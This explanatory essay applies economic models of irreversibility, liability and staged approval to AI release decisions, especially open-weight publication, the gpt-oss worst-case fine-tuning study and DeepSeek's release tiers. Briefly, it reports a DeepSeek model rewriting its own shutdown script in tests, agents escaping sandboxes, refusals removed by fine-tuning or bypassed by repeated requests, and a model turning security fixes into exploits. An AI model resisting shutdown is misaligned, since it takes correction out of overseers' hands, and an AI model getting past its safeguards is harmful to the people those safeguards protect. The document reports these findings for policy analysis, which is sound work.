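Fisher and Hanemann also answered a more serious objection. The original result assumes that information arrives without the project going ahead, but sometimes the project itself produces the information. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil, so the need to learn is a reason to do some drilling.

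They accepted the point but thought it seldom applied to conservation, where the main uncertainty is usually about what would be lost. Biologists can study the medicinal value of a valley's plants without flooding the valley. They added that even when a project must go ahead to produce information, a small part of the project may be enough. An oil company can drill a few exploratory wells before developing a full oilfield, just as a drug company can test a drug on a few hundred patients before selling it nationally.

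### Two answers for AI

Two recent economic models of AI also differ on where information comes from. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an AI-like technology that can spread through every part of the economy and may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, some industries will be unable to go back to the old technology. Society grows more confident with each year that passes without a disaster, regardless of how many industries have adopted the technology. The best policy in this model is to adopt slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows.

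In their worked example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, half the industries using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times those industries' output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year.

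If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement can slow adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, even though it makes the technology more useful, because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. When they assume that damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead.

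The 40- and 60-year figures depend heavily on guesses. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters, and they acknowledge that all the main figures are very uncertain. The model is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its length.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes one assumption, so that regulators find out about harm only when people use the technology, and are more likely to find out as more people use it. Gans calls this learning by doing, in contrast to "lab learning", which needs no public use. If adoption is also reversible, learning becomes a reason to adopt faster.

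Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, damage of 4 in each. Without any chance to learn, adopting it makes sense only if the chance of harm is below 25%. Now suppose that releasing it to everyone reveals any harm by the end of the first period, and a recall then prevents all damage in the second. If *μ* is the chance of harm and later benefits count in full, the expected gain is

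(1 − 4*μ*) + (1 − *μ*) = 2 − 5*μ*

The expected value of release over the two periods is positive for any chance of harm below 40%. A regulator who thinks the chance is 28% expects a loss in the first period but a larger gain in the second, because the product stays on the market only if it proves harmless.

Applying Gans's model to these figures gives the share of people who should get the technology in the first period. In the last column, laboratory tests find half of all harmful technologies during that period.

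| Chance of harm | Only use reveals harm, and recall works | Only use reveals harm, and recall fails | Lab tests find half, and recall fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Everyone | 67% | Nobody |
| 28% | Everyone | 43% | Nobody |
| 45% | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

Even when adoption is irreversible, Gans's regulator may release the technology to some people to learn from its use. Once laboratory tests can provide some of the same information, the best choice at 20% or 28% is to wait for the results and release to everyone if they are clear. Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman more than their conclusions suggest. They disagree mainly about whether learning requires public use, though Acemoglu and Lensman grant that early adoption in a few industries might be a useful experiment.

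AI developers learn in both ways. OpenAI's simulations based on old conversations are a form of lab learning, but Gans points out that lab learning will miss effects that depend on how a whole society adapts. For example, generative AI might weaken students' motivation at first and later give them new ways to learn. Acemoglu and Lensman fear that chatbots might be impossible to remove from education even if they proved harmful.

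The case for learning by doing is much weaker when the harm could be catastrophic, because people may learn of the risk only through the catastrophe. If the damage in Gans's model were 1,000 times the benefit instead of four times, release would make sense only if the chance of harm were below about 0.2%, even with a perfect recall afterwards. Without learning, the limit would be 0.1%. More periods of benefit would raise the limit, but the first period's damage would still be the main factor in the decision. Gans had more familiar harms in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity.

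A middle course is to learn from limited use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether to release an AI system at once or test it in a sandbox, a restricted setting for experiments. After testing, the regulator would release or withdraw the system. This works only if the sandbox can contain the system, so agents that can break out of a test pose a problem.

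### Liability, withdrawal and approval

Even without a regulator, a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have a reason to wait when waiting was worthwhile. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules work better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the full harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

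Developers usually know more about their AI models than officials do, which favours liability for ordinary faults. The possibility of severe harm counts against liability, because the damage can exceed what a company is able to pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion plans a release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and a $500 million safeguard would remove the risk. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying for society. But the company can lose no more than $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million, and it would save money by going without the safeguard. It would have even less reason to buy the safeguard if victims could not prove which model had harmed them.

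Regulators make mistakes for a different reason. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), the regulator lacks perfect information, so its rules are too strict in some cases and too lax in others. Shavell concludes that using rules and liability together is generally better than relying on either alone.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) adds withdrawal and follows a product over time. Before release, a company pays for tests, and the results raise or lower everyone's confidence that the product is good. A regulator approves the product when confidence is high enough, and withdraws it if evidence from use later brings confidence down to a second, lower threshold. A product can therefore stay on sale with evidence too weak to get it approved. One reason is that withdrawal is final in this model, while staying on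 the market brings more information.

The best mix depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company:

- If the company captures all of the benefit, making it pay for all the harm is enough.
- If others get a moderate share, the best result comes from approval, withdrawal and some liability together.
- If others get most of it, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, liability would discourage companies from doing the research. The regulator should drop it and be more lenient about approval and withdrawal.

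This is the best economic case for relying more on evidence after release. Henry and colleagues thought COVID-19 vaccines should get earlier approval for this reason. Their main model also assumes that test results become public and that the regulator withdraws the product as soon as the evidence justifies it. Neither assumption held for Vioxx, since Merck held unpublished trial data and the drug stayed on sale for years after the warning sign in the VIGOR trial.

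In an appendix, Henry and colleagues consider harm that arrives as a single disaster instead of building up gradually through bad results. Until the disaster, everyone grows more confident that the product is safe, so nobody withdraws it. The regulator withdraws it immediately afterwards, but the harm is done. Withdrawal is therefore no longer a useful way to control the risk, leaving only approval and liability.

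Shavell's work suggests that liability will also fail if the disaster would cost far more than the company could pay. Approval is then the only one of the three that can prevent the harm. Even approval may work poorly, because the regulator may have no reliable test for the danger. In that case the regulator can refuse approval until someone develops a test, or knowingly accept the risk, but it cannot count on a later recall to correct a mistake.

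### When waiting is the irreversible mistake

Deaths that occur while a regulator reviews a drug are as irreversible as deaths the drug causes. The OECD notes more generally that both the costs of a policy and the benefits people forgo can be irreversible. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes precaution against irreversible harm as paying a premium to keep one's options open while learning more, but that premium can be too high.

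Suppose a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year, and a regulator considers another six months of trials. The wait would cost about 5,000 lives. If there is a 1% chance that the drug has a hidden fatal effect, and the trials would find it half the time, the wait is worthwhile only if the effect would kill more than a million people before a recall could stop it:

1% × 50% × 1,000,000 = 5,000

Few drugs could do that much damage, so the regulator should approve this one and watch it closely. But for a sedative that saves no lives, even a small chance of permanent injury justifies the trials, because its buyers lose little by waiting.

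Most new AI models are closer to the sedative, because users still have the previous model. But a model that helps doctors treat a fatal disease or engineers repair a power grid could be closer to the life-saving drug. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that delay can also remove options, because some actions are possible only for a limited time. If criminals are six months away from having a model that finds software flaws, defenders who receive a similar model in seven months will have lost the chance to fix those flaws first.

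In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a planner decides for the whole economy. The option to release later is worth less to a single developer, because competitors may release first. Even so, a delay of a few months may be long enough to repair the most exposed systems.

A regulator can usually correct an overly cautious decision sooner than anyone can repair a catastrophe. It can approve the product next month, and the losses from delay then stop growing. But it will not learn of its mistake from the product's record, because nobody is using the product. It therefore has to set a date for the next decision and say what evidence would change its mind. Otherwise, a temporary wait may continue long after it has stopped producing new information.

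## Why published weights rule out reliance on recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Within a month, thousands of people may have copies that work as well as the original. Monitoring may still reveal a problem, but nobody can end the exposure. Holding a product back is reversible, because a regulator can still approve it the next month.

### What a developer gives up

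According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to limit misuse by monitoring use, banning users, strengthening safeguards after someone finds a flaw, or withdrawing the model.

| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | The provider can keep every conversation | The developer sees only what users choose to share |
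| Banning a user | Cuts off that account | Has no effect on a copy |
| Fixing a fault | Reaches every user at once | Reaches people who choose to download the new version |
| Recall | Ends use within hours | Ends new downloads from the official site |
| Lessons for the next model | Come from logs and complaints | Come from researchers, news reports and volunteers |
| Warning defenders | Possible | Possible |

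A recall notice can still reduce the harm a published model does to its own users, but it may not stop people from using the model to harm others. Suppose a million people have downloaded a model, and 99% of them delete it when the developer asks. If the model gives bad medical advice, the recall has removed 99% of the danger to its users. But if it helps people carry out attacks, the recall may have achieved nothing, because the attackers are probably among the 10,000 who kept their copies.

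Safeguards are also easier to remove from a downloaded copy, and the download does not include the provider's filters. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the evaluation group Concordia AI found that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters and 40% without them.

A downloaded model still tends to refuse dangerous requests, because the developer trained that tendency into the weights. But anyone who has the weights can remove it with further training, usually with little loss of the model's other abilities. For some models, further training is hardly necessary. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

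### GPT-2, released by size

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early attempt to publish weights cautiously. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how OpenAI published the model in four sizes over nine months. The version with 124 million parameters came out in February and the one with 355 million in May, followed by versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with automated posts.

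Most staged releases limit who can use a product, but OpenAI's limited how capable the public version was. OpenAI could not recall a model size after publishing it, but it could decide not to publish the next one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the company hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that it published the two largest versions of GPT-2 partly because of the model's beneficial uses, what it had learned from outside partners, and its finding of "minimal evidence of misuse". That finding was reassuring but weak evidence that little misuse had occurred, since OpenAI had no logs of what people did with their copies and a skilled spammer would have left little trace.

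*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* also proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. This would help most before a developer releases the weights, when criticism can still change that decision.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Developers of earlier open models had usually tested how often the released version refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into.

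They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build an equally good model from nothing. Then they played that role with the larger of the two models:

1. They trained it to stop refusing. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and general ability held up.
2. They trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser to help it.
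3. They trained another on 264 hacking puzzles from security competitions.
4. They compared the results with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

OpenAI wanted to know whether gpt-oss could reach the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, this means giving beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that level.

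| Test | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Four of OpenAI's biology tests | One point above o3 on one test, below it on three |
| Biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About equal to o3, and 3 to 5 points above a DeepSeek model with a browser |
| Professional hacking puzzles | A slight gain that could be chance, and still below o3 |
| Simulated attacks on small networks | No successes without hints, for gpt-oss or o3 |

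OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss after an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High", according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025). On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

This was a much better test than counting refusals, and parts of it were deliberately cautious. It used OpenAI's training methods, which few attackers have. The team also left the rival open models unmodified, so the test probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

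But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what the model can do. Their training data was small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and they gave the model only basic tools. They also estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, though on a live system so many failures would attract attention.

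The study also measured only what a skilled attacker could do with the methods of 2025. If someone finds a better way to retrain a hosted model or equip it with tools, the provider can test the model again and tighten access. The gpt-oss weights will remain available to attackers as methods improve, so a review before publication has to leave a margin for methods that do not exist yet.

### How developers decided in 2026

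Thinking Machines, an American AI company, put its open-weight model Inkling through a similar process. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and a study of what the model could do after hostile retraining. The outside organisations tested for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, help with weapons or hacking, and attempts by the model to escape control. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

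Several Chinese companies have tried to make the weights themselves less dangerous. Moonshot said on 24 October that it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This kind of safeguard at least comes with the download, but it may not last. Thinking Machines regards removing dangerous knowledge as an open research question. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss and saw no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

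DeepSeek had gone further than most developers in publishing model weights. According to its website, it publishes all of them for anyone to download and use. On 3 December 2026, it set conditions for the first time. Its new policy requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights, and DeepSeek must test every model it intends to publish without the filters that protect the hosted version. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

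| Tier | Ability in that area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against fixed "red lines", measures to reduce risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

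This is a real requirement for release, and passing review as a hosted model is not enough to meet it. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. The company's own managers and staff also sit on the committee.

The policy's status is also uncertain. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) found on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026).

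### Small added risk

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek all relied partly on marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects few people and deprives honest users of its benefits. This argument is sound for a single release, and marginal risk is easier to estimate than total risk.

Judging each model's risk only against that of earlier models can fail badly over a series of releases. Suppose each new open model is 10% more dangerous than the best one before it. Each developer adds little, but the danger nearly doubles after seven releases and is almost ten times as high after 24. Wallace and colleagues warned of this outcome and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk.

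DeepSeek's lowest tier has the same weakness. A model that needs committee approval today would need only a standard evaluation next month if a competitor published a stronger one. DeepSeek's red lines protect against this, but they apply only to the upper two tiers.

Models with equal scores can also differ in how dangerous they are. Thinking Machines therefore considered whether Inkling's ease of use, or its ability to handle images and sound, would help people do harm even if it provided no new information. Price matters too. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the cheaper model.

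### The safety case for openness

Publishing weights removes one of the main obstacles researchers faced with Vioxx, when only Merck held all the data. Any competent laboratory can then run its own tests, examine the network's internals and publish the results without the developer's permission. AISI does some research that requires access to weights.

Open models also help defenders. A hospital or a bank can run one on its own machines without sending confidential data to another company, and no provider can change or retire it. Hosted models may refuse to analyse an attack because their filters cannot distinguish defenders from attackers. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) credits a Chinese model with helping to stop the attack on Hugging Face in July, and argues that closed models are not inherently safer.

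Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open models are Chinese and wants the United States to make safer ones a national priority. If American companies publish no weights, open models will still spread, and others will choose their safeguards.

These benefits are large enough to justify publishing the weights of many models. They are a weaker reason to publish a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, because outside scrutiny would reveal the danger after no one could remove it. Defenders can often get much of the benefit from restricted access to a hosted model, and the developer can still publish the weights later.

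### Can a hosted period serve as the trial?

A developer could host a model first, watch it in use, and publish the weights if nothing went wrong. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to the investor Tunguz, and had said it would publish the weights at the end of the month, which left about two weeks to watch it first.

Two weeks of heavy use of a hosted model can reveal a common fault, as a weekend did with GPT-4o. But a hosted model has filters, and its users cannot normally retrain it. Judging the weights by the hosted model's record would be like selling clozapine without blood tests because patients who had the tests did well. An attacker who knows that the weights will be published also has good reason to wait for them.

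Thinking Machines suggests stages that would make the trial more realistic, including access for vetted defenders and hosted fine-tuning, in which customers adapt a model on the company's machines. The company could then see what people do when they can change the model, but not what they do when they are unmonitored.

A more ambitious version of the argument treats other companies' hosted models as the trial. Open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, so by the time an open model reaches a given level of ability, millions of people have already used hosted models at that level. If the ability were disastrous in itself, some sign of harm should have appeared by then.

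The length of this trial depends on how one measures the lag. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared overall benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks general ability and hacking. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates public tests from private ones, which developers cannot study in advance.

| Comparison | Lag behind closed models |
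|---|---|
| Overall scores, Raschka | About 3 months |
| Overall ability since January 2026, Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Public benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks, from the same analysis | 8 to 10 months |
| Hacking, AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Even the longest of these periods is short for harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot. The trial is also a poor test for sudden harms, because it covers a different product. The public has used Anthropic's strongest hacking models only behind filters. An open model of equal skill would be the first at that level that anyone could use without supervision, so six months without serious incidents on the hosted models would provide little evidence about what would happen after its release.

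Two models with similar scores can also behave quite differently, because their developers trained them on different data and for different purposes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the non-profit SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model was only a few months behind leading American models on hacking and biology tasks, but it refused none of the dangerous ones.

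Experience with one model shows what to look for in another. After RotaShield, Merck knew to check its own vaccine for bowel obstruction, but it still had to run the trial. Similarly, a failure in a hosted model is a good reason to test an open model for the same failure, but the open model still needs testing even if the hosted one has a clean record.

The lag is more useful as time to prepare, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get open models that can exploit them. AISI makes this case, but cautions that the lag it measured doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

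Publishing a security fix can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, a later open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. A few months' warning therefore protects people only if the fixes also reach their computers quickly.

### When a hosted model gets out

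A hosted period can also end before the developer intends. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

Theft of a model's weights removes the developer's control over them, just as publication does. Fewer people may get the model, since a thief can keep the file private, but a criminal group or a hostile government is more dangerous than the average downloader. A developer that relies on recall therefore has to secure the weights as soon as training ends, even while only its own staff use the model.

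A provider can also lose control of a model through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs, but this is slower and less complete than publishing the weights. The copier never gets the original weights, and the new model usually learns only some of the original's abilities. However, it may not learn the original's refusals, and it runs without the host's filters. A provider can make distillation harder by limiting how much output each account can generate and by closing suspicious accounts. But if someone has been collecting outputs for a month, switching off the model only prevents them from collecting more, and they keep the outputs they already have.
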